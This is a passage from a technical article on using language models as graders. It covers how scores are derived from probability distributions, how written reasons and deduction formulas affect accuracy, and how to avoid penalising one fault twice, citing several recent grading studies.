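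$$\text{mean score} = \sum_s s \times P(s)$$

Here $P(s)$ is the probability the model assigns to score $s$. Take two imaginary answers:

| | P(5) | P(6) | P(7) | Most likely score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 6 | 6.25 |
| Answer B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 6 | 5.75 |

Both answers get a 6 if the user reads only the most likely score. The means show that the grader leans towards a 7 for answer A and a 5 for answer B.

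*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether this extra information is useful and how written reasons affect it. Four models scored answers one at a time from 1 to 9, either directly or after writing a brief explanation. The main test used 2,985 pairs of answers from RewardBench, each with a preferred answer. A grader earned a full point for scoring the preferred answer higher and half a point for a tie. The table shows the resulting accuracy in percent.

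| Model | Most likely score, with reasons | Most likely score, no reasons | Mean score, with reasons | Mean score, no reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Every model did best with the mean score and no written reasons. Adding reasons lowered the result by only 0.6 points for GPT-4o, but by 6.6 to 10.6 points for the three small models. When the most likely score was used instead of the mean, GPT-4o did slightly better with reasons, by 1.1 points on this dataset and 1.4 on a second.

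The mean helps partly because it breaks ties. Without reasons, GPT-4o's most likely scores were equal for 17% of the pairs, and the mean favoured the preferred answer in 72% of those. Llama's were equal for 35% of the pairs, and the mean favoured the preferred answer in 69% of those.

Written reasons remove much of this information. On the nine-point scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's possible scores for an answer averaged about 0.8 points without reasons and 0.3 with them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model commits itself to one line of reasoning and loses its initial uncertainty. The overall probability of a score depends on all the analyses $r$ that the model might have written:

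$$P(s) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(s \mid r)$$

Each run contains only one of these analyses. Suppose the grader deducts a point for the blue-sky explanation's length in half of its possible analyses and gives it a 5, but overlooks the length in the other half and gives it a 6. Any single run will then make its score look almost certain, even though the grader is evenly split between 5 and 6 across runs.

A deduction list should have an even stronger effect. Once the grader has written 10 − 3 − 1 − 1, nearly all the probability is on 5, so the mean over possible scores barely differs from 5. The uncertainty was in earlier choices, such as whether to deduct 3 points or 4 for the ocean claim.

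Running the whole analysis several times and averaging the scores recovers some of that uncertainty. Wen and colleagues tested this with a prompt that includes scored examples and asks for an analysis before the score. Averaging 20 runs instead of using one raised the correlation with human scores for both models on all five datasets, by 0.002 to 0.073. But averaging 20 runs takes 20 times as much compute, and averaging didn't reliably help the one-step proof grader of Mahdavi and colleagues.

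### Models that already reason

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. For these models, listing strengths and weaknesses may repeat work they have already done.

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge et al., 2025) compared graders with and without this kind of thinking. The graders saw a picture, a question and two answers, and picked the better answer on a single criterion, such as clarity or factual accuracy. The benchmark contains 1,425 human judgements of this kind. About 70% concern open-ended questions, and the rest reasoning problems in subjects such as mathematics and science.

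The table shows how often the graders agreed with people, as a percentage. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.

| Model | Open-ended, no thinking | Open-ended, thinking | Reasoning, no thinking | Reasoning, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.1 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.2 | 60.6 | 56.9 | 70.7 |
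| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.4 | 65.1 | 71.4 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.5 | 64.9 | 71.4 | 73.9 |

Thinking helped both small models, especially Qwen on reasoning problems. For the large models, the changes ranged from −1.6 to +2.5 points, and differences that small could be chance. InternVL is the cleaner comparison because the researchers switched thinking on and off in the same model, whereas the two Qwen versions also differed in training.

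The prompt already asked every grader for a detailed justification before its verdict, so the experiment measures how much thinking helps a grader that also writes out its reasons. A user of the template needs to know whether writing out reasons helps a model that already thinks. If thinking and written reasons improve grading in the same way, a large model that already thinks should gain little accuracy from the lists. The strong GCSE results also suggest this, since that prompt asked only for a mark. But neither study compared the same thinking model with and without the lists.

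Thinking also weakens the case for putting the score last. The model may settle on a 5 while thinking and then write a list of deductions to match. The list would then justify a score the model had already chosen, even though it comes first on the page.

The lists can also cause errors, because each entry can influence the next. Xiong and colleagues found this when they asked for verdicts on all the criteria in one response instead of one at a time. GPT-4o's agreement with people on open-ended questions fell from 69.6% to 64.9%, while GPT-5's rose from 68.5% to 70.4%. In one example, a user asked for a man's age as a single decade, and one answer gave "late 30s to early 40s". OpenAI's o4-mini counted this only against the answer's completeness when it judged the criteria separately, but when it judged them together, it also counted it against factual accuracy and reversed its verdict on that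 criterion.

### Do the listed reasons produce the score?

Readers of a deduction list will assume that the listed faults determined the score. One way to investigate this is to compare the grader's reasons with a human examiner's. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) did this in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, using 30 emails that US college students had written in Chinese. Seven models and two certified examiners scored the emails from 0 to 6, and written reasons were available from one of the examiners.

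The researchers used software to turn each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how similar the models' explanations were to the examiner's. The maximum similarity is 1.

| Model | QWK with the examiner | Similarity of reasons, same score | Similarity of reasons, one point apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
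| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

For six of the seven models tested by Hua and colleagues, the model's reasons were more like the examiner's when their scores differed by one point than when they matched, although Gemini 2.0's figure for one-point differences rests on a single email. Similarity was lower when the scores were two points apart, but only 14 comparisons fell into that group. These results mostly contradict the paper's conclusion that the reasons were more alike when the scores matched. GPT-4o's scores agreed best with the examiner's, but its reasons resembled the examiner's much less than o1's did.

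These patterns are tentative because they come from 30 emails and one examiner's reasons. The similarity measure is also crude, since two explanations can discuss the same grammar mistakes but disagree about how serious they are. Even if the model's reasons matched the examiner's perfectly, that wouldn't show that they produced the model's score. A more direct test would be to delete a fault from the grader's list, let the model continue from the edited text and see whether the score rises. The older GPT-4's ratings changed when it gave its reasons first, which is indirect evidence that written reasons can influence the score.

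Reasons for a score can be useful even if they differ from the human examiner's. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025, *Through the Judge's Eyes*) started with texts that people had scored without explaining why. They had a model reason about each text several times and kept only the reasoning that ended in the human score. They then used this reasoning to train other graders and to write clearer scoring instructions, and both improved agreement with people.

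The researchers point out that matching the human score makes the reasoning more plausible but doesn't guarantee that people reasoned the same way. The same applies to a deduction list. A grader that took 4 points off the blue-sky explanation for having no diagram and 1 for its length would also give it a 5, without noticing the false claim about the ocean.

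## Turning faults into points: weights, caps and arithmetic

After the grader lists an answer's faults, steps 5 and 6 turn the list into a score. The grader decides how many points to deduct for each fault, and then the grader or a program does the subtraction. Either step can go wrong even when every listed fault is real.

### The deduction formula

In its simplest form, the score is the maximum minus the sum of the deductions, but never less than the bottom of the scale:

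$$\text{score} = \max\Big(m,\; M - \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\Big)$$

Here $M$ is the highest possible score, $m$ is the lowest, $n$ is the number of distinct faults and $w_i$ is the number of points deducted for fault $i$. For the blue-sky explanation, $M$ is 10 and the three deductions are 3, 1 and 1, so the score is 5.

Clipping stops a score from falling below the bottom of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, an answer with 12 points of deductions scores 0 instead of −2. An answer with 10 points of deductions also scores 0, so the formula can't separate bad answers from worse ones.

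There are four common variations:

| Variation | Points off | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weight by severity | A fixed amount for each severity level | The grader picks a level instead of a number |
| Charge by count | $k \times d$, for $k$ occurrences at $d$ points each | Repeating a fault costs more |
| Cap a category | $\min(C,\ k \times d)$, where $C$ is the cap | Faults beyond the cap cost nothing |
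| Divide by length | $\sum_i w_i / L$, for a text of $L$ words | The same fault costs a long text less |

All of these schemes assume that faults add up, so enough small faults count as much as one large one. They also have no term for how good an answer is, so two answers without faults get the same score even if every reader would prefer one of them.

### Severity weights and length

The best-known severity weights come from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme for scoring translations by their errors. It deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major error and usually 25 for a critical error. Some versions have no critical level. *Text-Only vs. Image-Aware VLM Judges for Manga Translation Evaluation* (Kimura and Suzuki, 2026), for example, uses only neutral, minor and major.

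Choosing among three labels is easier than choosing any number of points, but the labels' point values are far apart. Suppose a teacher shrinks the MQM weights to fit a 10-point scale, so that an answer loses 10 points for a critical error, 2 for a major one and 0.4 for a minor one. The grader labels the blue-sky explanation's excess length and unexplained term as minor errors. The answer then scores 7.2 if the grader labels the false claim about the ocean as major, but 0 if it labels the claim as critical.

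Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026), in *LQM*, use the MQM weights to score translations between English and Arabic dialects, and divide the total by the length of the translation. People, not a model, mark the errors and their severity. With $D$ for the total points deducted and $L$ for the number of words, the formula amounts to:

$$\text{LQM score} = \max\Big(0,\; 100 - \frac{100\,D}{L}\Big)$$

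A translation with one major and two minor errors has 7 penalty points. It scores 93 (100 − 700/100) if it is 100 words long, but 65 (100 − 700/20) if it is 20 words long. A single critical error reduces the score of any translation of 25 words or fewer to zero.

Dividing by length makes sense for translations, since a long text offers more chances for error and the original largely determines the translation's length. But the writer of an open-ended answer chooses its length, and padding would dilute the deductions. Suppose the ocean claim is critical and the blue-sky explanation's other two faults are minor. The deductions then total 27 points over 150 words, for an LQM score of 82. Cutting 40 harmless words would bring the answer within the user's limit and remove one minor fault, but the score would fall to 76, because 26 points would be divided by only 110 words. A prompt for grading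 open-ended answers should therefore use fixed deductions.

### Caps and bonuses in the Teaching Monster protocol

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge*, describe a full deduction protocol and compare its results with people's preferences. In this competition, AI systems made teaching videos for a specified learner, such as a seventh-grader who has never studied genetics. An LLM grader scored each video from 1 to 5 on accuracy, teaching logic, fit to the learner and engagement. The protocol for each of these four scores is:

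1. Start at 4.0.
2. For faults graded by severity, subtract an amount that depends on the level. On accuracy, failing to explain the reason for one key concept costs 0.5, and presenting every formula as a bare fact costs 1.5.
3. For faults graded by count, multiply the number of occurrences by a fixed amount. Each scientific error costs 0.3 and each minor slip costs 0.2. No single type of counted fault can cost more than 2.0 in total.
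4. Add a bonus of up to 1.0, equal to the share of the available bonus items that the video earns.
5. Clip the result to between 1 and 5.

For example, if a video leaves one key concept unexplained, contains two scientific errors and one minor slip, and earns one of the five bonus items for accuracy, its accuracy score is 4.0 − 0.5 − 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.9.

The cap limits the total deduction when the grader repeatedly flags the same kind of fault, but it also leaves some real faults unpenalised. The seventh scientific error reaches the cap, so a video with 20 such errors loses no more for them than a video with seven. If it has no other faults, its accuracy score can't fall below 2.0, but a video on a different topic from its title loses 4.0 points for that single fault. These amounts reflect the organisers' view of what matters, and a grader that applies them perfectly will reproduce that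 view, whether or not other people share it.

The grader's scores for the best systems did not match people's preferences. The grader scored 1,612 videos from 77 teams. 59 people then compared the ten highest-scoring systems by watching pairs of videos and choosing the one that would better help the learner. The rank correlation between the grader's ranking and the human ranking was −0.17. The grader's top two systems came eighth and tenth in the human ranking.

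With only ten systems, that correlation is very uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.5. The ten were also the systems the grader had scored highest, so their average scores across the four dimensions ranged only from 4.47 to 4.66. The result therefore doesn't show that the grader was useless. The grader did separate off-topic and placeholder videos from serious ones, and when it scored the same video three times, the standard deviation was typically only 0.14.

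The protocol helps explain why the best scores were so close. A good video has few faults to deduct for, so its score depends mostly on bonuses, and some of those hardly varied. On one item, whether calculation crowds out the concepts, the grader recorded a judgement for 99.7% of the ten systems' videos. The judgement was almost always favourable, so the item raised nearly every score and did little to distinguish the systems. The human raters explained their choices mainly by the visuals, coverage and examples, and could prefer one video's examples even when neither video had faults.

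The organisers also tested a system that retrieved existing human-made videos. The grader gave it an average accuracy score of 2.12, far below the competitors' average of 4.31, mostly because the videos covered the requested topic only partly or not at all. Yet human raters preferred its videos in 8 of 9 comparisons with the system they had ranked fifth, and in 6 of 9 with the one they had ranked second. The comparisons are few, but they suggest that the protocol penalised incomplete coverage much more heavily than people did.

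### What a deduction entry should contain

A useful entry in a deduction list states the rule the answer broke, quotes the relevant passage, gives the number of points deducted, and explains how the passage breaks the rule. A teacher or student can then dispute one deduction without regrading the whole answer.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW*, built a grader that produces entries like this for university homework on electrical circuits. Their rubrics sort faults into five types: equations, method, units, calculation and incomplete work. Each type has numbered rules, a deduction for each rule and a cap on the total for that type. One entry from a sample report looks like this:

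| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | E1, incorrect differential equation |
| Evidence | The equation, copied from the student's solution |
| Amount | 0.04 |
| Reason | The voltage source lacks its factor of 1/*LC* |

The grader, GPT-5.1, produces these parts in two rounds. In the first, it reads the solution and returns the rule, the amount and a short comment for each deduction, and a subtotal for each type of fault. Software outside the model then applies the caps and calculates the total. In the second round, the model receives its own deductions and adds the quoted evidence and a fuller reason.

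The quotation therefore comes too late to affect the amount. The second prompt also tells the model to explain every deduction and gives it no way to withdraw one, so if it finds no support for a deduction, it has to justify it anyway or leave the evidence blank. A blank is a good sign that a person should check the entry. The template avoids this problem by requiring quotations in step 4, before the grader deducts any points.

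The sample entry also shows why software should check more than the caps. The rubric sets a deduction of 0.01 for rule E1 and a cap of 0.04 for all equation faults together. The grader took off 0.04 for one fault, and the cap didn't catch this because the deduction was exactly at the limit. This couldn't happen if the model returned only the rule number and the software looked up the amount.

Sun and colleagues compared the grader's deductions with an expert's on 513 solutions, using expert-corrected transcriptions of the handwriting. They did the same with a graduate teaching assistant's deductions.

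| Agreement with the expert on | GPT-5.1 | Teaching assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the solution has any fault | 89.5% | 83.6% |
| The types of fault | 78.4% | 82.5% |
| The types and the exact points | 74.5% | 81.3% |

The model was better than the assistant at noticing that a solution had an error, but worse at identifying the error and deciding how many points to deduct. The 74.5% is also less impressive than it looks, because about 72% of the solutions were correct. If the expert took nothing off those, a grader that never deducted a point would have matched the expert about 72% of the time.

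The percentages imply that the model found the right types of fault but deducted the wrong amount in 20 solutions, compared with 6 for the assistant. That is a substantial share of the about 143 solutions that had any faults, especially since the rubric gives the deduction for every rule.

### Who does the arithmetic

To get from the list to the final score, the model can add up its own deductions, a program can add them up, or the model can look over its list and give an overall score without calculating.

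Bhardwaj, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *MITRA-Swarm*, tested how well a model calculates a score from its own list of errors. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge English translations of 1,000 Sanskrit verses by 12 versions of a translation system. The prompt told the judge to list every error with its severity, the exact words and a short explanation, and then to calculate a score by starting from 100 and subtracting 1, 5 or 25 points for each error, with a minimum of 0. The researchers then recalculated each score from the judge's list.

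The judge's total was wrong for 96.4% of the translations, by an average of 16.4 points. Adding three worked examples to the prompt helped, but on a smaller sample the total was still wrong for 79.3%, by an average of 8.5 points.

An average gap of 16 points is easier to explain if the judge ignored the formula and scored on overall impression than if it made arithmetic mistakes. It listed only about three errors per verse, and even a small model can usually subtract three small numbers from 100. A larger or newer model might follow the formula more faithfully, but a few lines of code will do the sum correctly every time, so there is little reason to rely on the model for it.

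Recalculating the scores in code doesn't correct the severity labels, though. The recalculated scores averaged between 85.2 and 85.9 for all 12 versions of the system. For the simplest version, the judge listed about 3.2 errors per verse, and 14.7 points were deducted, or about 4.6 per error. That is close to the 5 points for a major error, so the judge probably labelled most errors as major. If a grader gives nearly every fault the same severity, the score depends almost entirely on how many faults it lists.

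*Using AI Large Language Models for Grading in Education* (Mok, Akhtar et al., 2024) tested four leading models on grading solutions to undergraduate physics problems. The models were prone to mathematical errors and to making things up, although a mark scheme brought their grading much closer to human performance. Adding up the marks in code can prevent errors in the total, but the model can still make mistakes when checking a student's integral.

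Giving an overall score after writing the list lets the model consider how faults combine and how good the rest of the answer is, which a fixed sum can't account for. For example, two faults that are harmless separately might together make an explanation impossible to follow. But the list no longer determines the score, so a student who successfully disputes a deduction can't work out what the new score should be.

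It isn't clear which kind of score is closer to human judgement. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the two kinds disagree when computed for the same lists, but they had no human scores to show which is better. A sensible compromise is to use the calculated score and record the model's overall score separately, as Kimura and Suzuki do in their study of manga translations. A large gap between the two suggests that some fault affected the model's overall score much more or less than its weight implies, and a person can then review that answer.

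### Why a correct list can give the wrong score

If the grader and a human examiner find the same faults and both add correctly, the difference between their scores depends only on how much they deduct for each fault:

$$g - h = \sum_i \left(w_i^{\text{human}} - w_i^{\text{grader}}\right)$$

Here $g$ is the grader's score and $h$ is the examiner's. A grader that takes off 3 points for the ocean claim gives the blue-sky explanation a 5, while an examiner who takes off 5 points gives it a 3, even though their lists are identical. Adding a constant to the grader's scores wouldn't fix this, because it would also change the scores of answers that don't contain such a claim.

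*RealMath-Eval* shows how large these differences can get. The benchmark contains 224 real exam answers from high-school students, 16 for each of 14 problems on topics such as trigonometry, sequences and derivatives. Experts scored every answer with a step-by-step mark scheme. When a second expert scored 50 answers without seeing the first scores, the two scores matched exactly on 82% of them and never differed by two points or more.

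Four models from late 2025 and early 2026 then scored the answers with the same mark scheme:

| Grader | Exact agreement | Off by two points or more | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 2.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 2.96 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 5.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 7.57 |

The mean squared error between the two experts was 0.18. The models did much worse here than on the GCSE answers, where the best of them matched a second examiner. They did better on solutions that other models had written to the same problems, with Gemini reaching 67.6% exact agreement. A test that uses only machine-written answers can therefore make a grader look much better than it is.

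The prompt had the grader award credit for each correct step rather than deduct points, and give the score before a brief explanation. The results are therefore not a test of the template, but they do show how a grader can recognise a fault and still misjudge how much it should lower the score.

In one case, a student simplifying a trigonometric function replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x*, and the rest of the solution analysed the wrong function. The expert gave it 2 points out of 14. Gemini identified the mistake as a major error but credited most of the later work and awarded 11 points.

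In another case, a student had to find when a sequence is geometric, meaning that each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number. The student checked only the first three terms, which doesn't prove it for the rest, and later left a term out of a sum. Gemini pointed out both faults and took 1 point off the first part and 3 off the second, for a score of 10 out of 14. The expert gave the answer 5. Gemini found the important faults and added up its marks correctly, but it took off 4 points where the expert took off 9.

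The researchers chose these cases to illustrate large disagreements, so the cases don't show how often this happens. The researchers also classified all 64 answers on which Gemini was off by two points or more. The most common cause, with 26 answers, was disagreement about how severely to penalise a mistake, often because Gemini gave credit for work that followed from it. Another 20 involved gaps in the logic that the expert penalised more heavily than Gemini did, and 18 involved skipped steps or unusual presentation.

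Requiring Gemini to verify each step before scoring raised the share of answers it misgraded by two points or more from 28.7% to 34.8%. Showing it two scored answers to the same problem, one strong and one weak, lowered the share only to 26.0%, and doing the same with Qwen made its grading slightly worse. None of these prompts gave a fixed deduction for each kind of mistake or told the grader how much credit to give for correct work after an error.

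## Penalising one fault twice, and how a prompt can prevent it

Every entry in a deduction list can describe a real fault and carry a reasonable deduction, and the score can still be too low because two entries describe the same fault. Double penalisation takes four forms:

| What the grader does | How it could happen with a blue-sky explanation |
|---|---|
| Charges one fault under two criteria | The false claim about the ocean costs points for accuracy and again for helpfulness |
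| Charges one fault each time it occurs | "Rayleigh scattering" costs a point at both uses |
| Charges a follow-on error as a new fault | The answer adds that skies are paler inland, far from the sea, and loses further points for that |
| Withholds credit for a missing step and also deducts points for the error that took its place | The answer gives the ocean as the only cause, so it misses the points for the correct cause and then loses 3 more for the false one |

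A follow-on error is a mistake that exists only because of an earlier one. The remark about inland skies is an example, since nobody would make it unless they believed the sky reflects the sea.

In the original example, charging by criterion and by occurrence is enough to bring the score down from 5 to 2:

| Fault | One charge per fault | Repeated charges |
|---|---|---|
| False claim about the ocean | 3 | 3 for accuracy, 2 for helpfulness |
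| Unexplained term | 1 | 1 at each of two uses |
| Too long | 1 | 1 |
| Total deducted | 5 | 8 |
| Score out of 10 | 5 | 2 |

Double penalties affect only some answers, so they can also change the ranking. Suppose one answer's only fault is the false claim, and another has four unrelated one-point faults. If the grader penalises each fault once, the answers score 7 and 6. If it penalises the false claim under both criteria, the first answer drops to 5 and ranks below the second.

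Deducting points more than once for the same kind of fault is sometimes right. Two different false claims are two faults, even though both concern accuracy, because correcting one leaves the other in place. Some schemes also deliberately deduct points for each error, as the teaching-video protocol did for scientific errors. Translation schemes need a convention for handling one error that appears in two places.

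### How ProofGrader penalised one flaw twice

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* documents the problem in ProofGrader, an LLM grader for competition proofs. The researchers collected 145 problems from six mathematics competitions held between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one proof per problem, for a total of 435.

Experts with olympiad or similar experience scored the proofs from 0 to 7, the usual olympiad scale. A 0 means an incorrect proof, 1 to 3 partial progress, 4 to 6 a nearly complete proof, and 7 a fully correct one. For 41% of the proofs, more than one expert gave a score, and those scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

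The experts used marking schemes that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for each problem from the reference solutions. Each scheme lists checkpoints that earn points, observations that earn nothing, and deductions for typical mistakes. The researchers then had six models grade the proofs with and without the reference solutions and the schemes. The table shows the mean absolute error in points.

| Grader | Neither | Reference only | Scheme only | Both |
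|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every model more than the reference solution did. Providing both reduced the error further only for o3. With neither, o3 scored proofs 0.92 points too high on average, and with both, its average signed error was almost zero.

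The experts had used the same schemes as the graders, which probably makes the graders look better than they would elsewhere. When the researchers gave o3 a newly generated scheme along with the reference, its error rose from 0.96 to between 1.16 and 1.20, still well below the 1.33 with the reference alone. The experts could also consult an AI-generated judgement before deciding on a score, which may have moved some of their scores closer to the models'.

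ProofGrader takes the median score from five runs of o3 with both inputs, and its mean absolute error is 0.93. It scored 10.8% of the proofs more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low. To find out why, the researchers read 50 proofs on which at least two of the five runs differed from the experts' score by two points or more.

Some of the low scores came from double penalisation. A single conceptual error could stop a proof from earning several checkpoints and also trigger a deduction for a "major error". Together, these could reduce the score of a proof with substantial progress to 0. The researchers' example, a proof of a problem from the Putnam undergraduate competition, analysed several cases correctly but ended with a wrong expression that contradicted its own reasoning.

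Another proof used a valid method but mislabelled a point in a geometric figure. Because of that one slip, ProofGrader treated all the later claims about angles and lines as unjustified. In a third case, DeepSeek-R1 began with incorrect equations, started again and reached a valid result. Human graders mark the final argument in such cases, but ProofGrader also penalised the abandoned attempt.

The researchers don't report how many of the 50 proofs showed each problem, so double penalisation may be rare. Double penalisation also didn't make ProofGrader harsh on average, because undeserved credit on other proofs offset it.

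### Credit and deductions for the same requirement

ProofGrader's "major error" problem can arise in any rubric that both awards and deducts points. The template only deducts points, so it avoids the problem unless its rubric also awards points for required content.

One of the marking schemes, for a polynomial problem from the 2025 US olympiad, shows how to avoid this double penalty. The scheme awards 1 point for the set-up, 2 for a counting argument, 2 for showing that two neighbouring coefficients are zero, and 2 for proving a lemma, the supporting result that completes the proof. It also caps the score at 5 for any proof with a flawed lemma.

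Suppose a proof is perfect except for the lemma, and the grader awards nothing for that checkpoint. The proof earns 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 points, so the ceiling takes nothing more. If the scheme had subtracted 2 points for a flawed lemma, the score would have been 3. With $E$ for the points earned, $C$ for the ceiling and $d$ for the deduction, the two rules are:

$$\text{with a ceiling: } \min(C,\,E) \qquad\qquad \text{with a deduction: } E - d$$

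A ceiling on the score is therefore safer than a deduction when the rubric already awards points for the same step. The scheme also deducts a flat 1 point for minor gaps, such as never using the fact that two roots differ. The proof needs that fact to show that the coefficients are zero, which is a checkpoint worth 2 points. A grader that awards only 1 of those points because of the gap, and then deducts another point for it, has penalised the same fault twice.

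The prompt that produced the schemes contains a rule against stacking, which allows only the largest deduction. This stops two deductions from adding up, but it doesn't stop a grader from withholding credit and also making a deduction for the same fault, which is the combination the researchers found in ProofGrader's errors.

A rubric writer may still want to deduct more for a false statement than for an omission, because an explanation that misleads a child is arguably worse than one that leaves out the cause. One criterion with three levels can do this without overlap, for example by giving 3 points for the correct cause, 1 for no cause, and 0 for a false one.

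### Grouping faults and separating criteria

For a list of deductions, the simplest remedy is to group the faults by root cause before assigning points. The grader can write down the correction that would remove each weakness, then merge the weaknesses that need the same correction. In the blue-sky example, deleting the sentence about the ocean may fix "inaccurate", "unhelpful" and "confusing for a child". It would also shorten the answer, but not by thirty words, so the excess length remains a separate fault.

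The root cause has to be something in the answer. Otherwise, a grader could blame every mistake on the writer's carelessness and merge the whole list into one fault. Asking for a specific correction to the text prevents this.

Criteria that don't overlap make the grouping easier. The rubric can assign each kind of fault to one criterion. For instance, false claims might count only under accuracy, and helpfulness might cover only whether the answer addresses the request. Where overlap is unavoidable, the rubric can limit the deduction to the criterion that the fault violates most seriously.

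Autorubric grades each criterion in a separate call, which keeps the judgements apart. But if the criteria overlap, no call can take account of what the others have deducted, so someone has to merge the lists of deductions before adding up the points.

Telling the grader to check its own work is unlikely to be enough to prevent double penalties. In the ProofGrader experiments, o3 and o4-mini graded each proof, criticised their own assessment and then gave a final verdict. The mean absolute error fell from 1.11 to 1.06 for o3 and rose from 1.40 to 1.42 for o4-mini. The models looked for any kind of mistake, so asking them to look specifically for duplicate penalties might work better.

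Models also break explicit rules. The prompt for writing the marking schemes prohibited deductions for minor calculation errors, but Gemini 2.5 Pro included them in several schemes, often enough that the experts stopped commenting on every case. A program can catch some repeated penalties for the same fault by flagging deductions that quote the same passage. It won't catch those for follow-on errors, because the errors appear in different passages.

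### The rule in the BenGER prompt

German law examiners use the term *Folgefehlerprinzip*, or follow-on-error principle, for the rule that a student shouldn't lose points twice for one error. The *BenGER* grading prompt cites this principle. If an early error affects later parts of the solution, the grader must judge the later argument as though the student's intermediate result were right, as long as the method is sound.

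The prompt needs such a rule because the ten criteria in its 100-point rubric overlap. A student who starts from the wrong legal provision could lose points for the structure of the analysis (worth 10), for legal knowledge (15) and for the correctness of the result (20). A student who overlooks the main problem could lose points for completeness and again for misjudging what deserved the most attention.

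The researchers tested the prompt on 45 solutions to 15 cases. Three reviewers graded each solution without seeing one another's scores, and GPT-5.4-mini graded it with the prompt. The table compares the model's scores with the reviewers' average.

| Solutions | Pearson | Kappa, pass or fail | Mean absolute error, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 by people, half of them with AI help | 0.76 | 0.60 | 10.8 |
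| 15 by models | 0.64 | 0.40 | 13.1 |

The reviewers' highest and lowest scores for the same solution differed by an average of 23.9 points. Given that much disagreement, the grader did reasonably well on the solutions written by people.

However, the figures don't show whether the follow-on rule improved GPT-5.4-mini's agreement with the reviewers. The researchers validated the rubric and the prompt only as a pair, and they report no test without the rule.

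The closest thing to such a test is a comparison of two prompts in the ProofGrader experiments. A detailed prompt told the grader, among other things, not to count two items twice if they fill the same logical gap, while a basic prompt gave minimal guidance. Mean absolute error was lower with the detailed prompt for o3 (0.96 versus 1.04) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.34 versus 1.42), and nearly the same with both prompts for o4-mini (1.37 and 1.36). These differences are small, and the prompts differ in too many ways to credit any one rule. The rule was also about awarding credit twice, not deducting points twice.

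A proper test would grade the same answers with and without the follow-on rule. Half of the answers would contain an early error that affects later steps, and the other half only independent errors. If the rule works as intended, it should raise scores mainly in the first half and bring them closer to human scores.

### When one error should cost more than one step

A rule against double punishment can also make a grader too lenient, because some errors invalidate everything that depends on them. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad and inserted errors meant to lower the score by a chosen number of points. Two experts scored the resulting 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs from 0 to 7, with a QWK of 0.76. The researchers gave errors in fundamental steps heavier penalties, since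 a gap there usually loses points on other criteria too.

Some graders missed this. Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored a proof that experts had given 0, grading it 16 times in each of two conditions. Its average score was 0.85 when it had only the problem and the proof, and 5.75 when it also had a reference solution and a marking scheme.

Under the marking scheme, the model awarded points for showing that a network of roads was connected and that no roads crossed. Without the scheme, it had declared both claims invalid because the proof defined the network wrongly. Ospanov and colleagues conclude that the model matched the proof's general approach to the scheme without properly checking the mathematics. On another proof that the experts had scored 0, the average score rose from 2.23 without the scheme to 6.94 with it.

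The researchers picked these cases for their large gaps, so they don't show how often graders add up credit for steps that an earlier error has made worthless. But 18 of the 20 graders in the study scored the proofs too high on average when given the reference and the scheme. GPT-5 was too high by 0.96 points and Gemini 3 Pro by 1.37. One appendix describes the graders as stricter than the experts under these conditions, but the main results show the opposite.

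The way the researchers made the proofs may have contributed. A correct solution with a few inserted errors still looks much like the reference, so a grader that checks it against the scheme item by item will find something resembling nearly every checkpoint.

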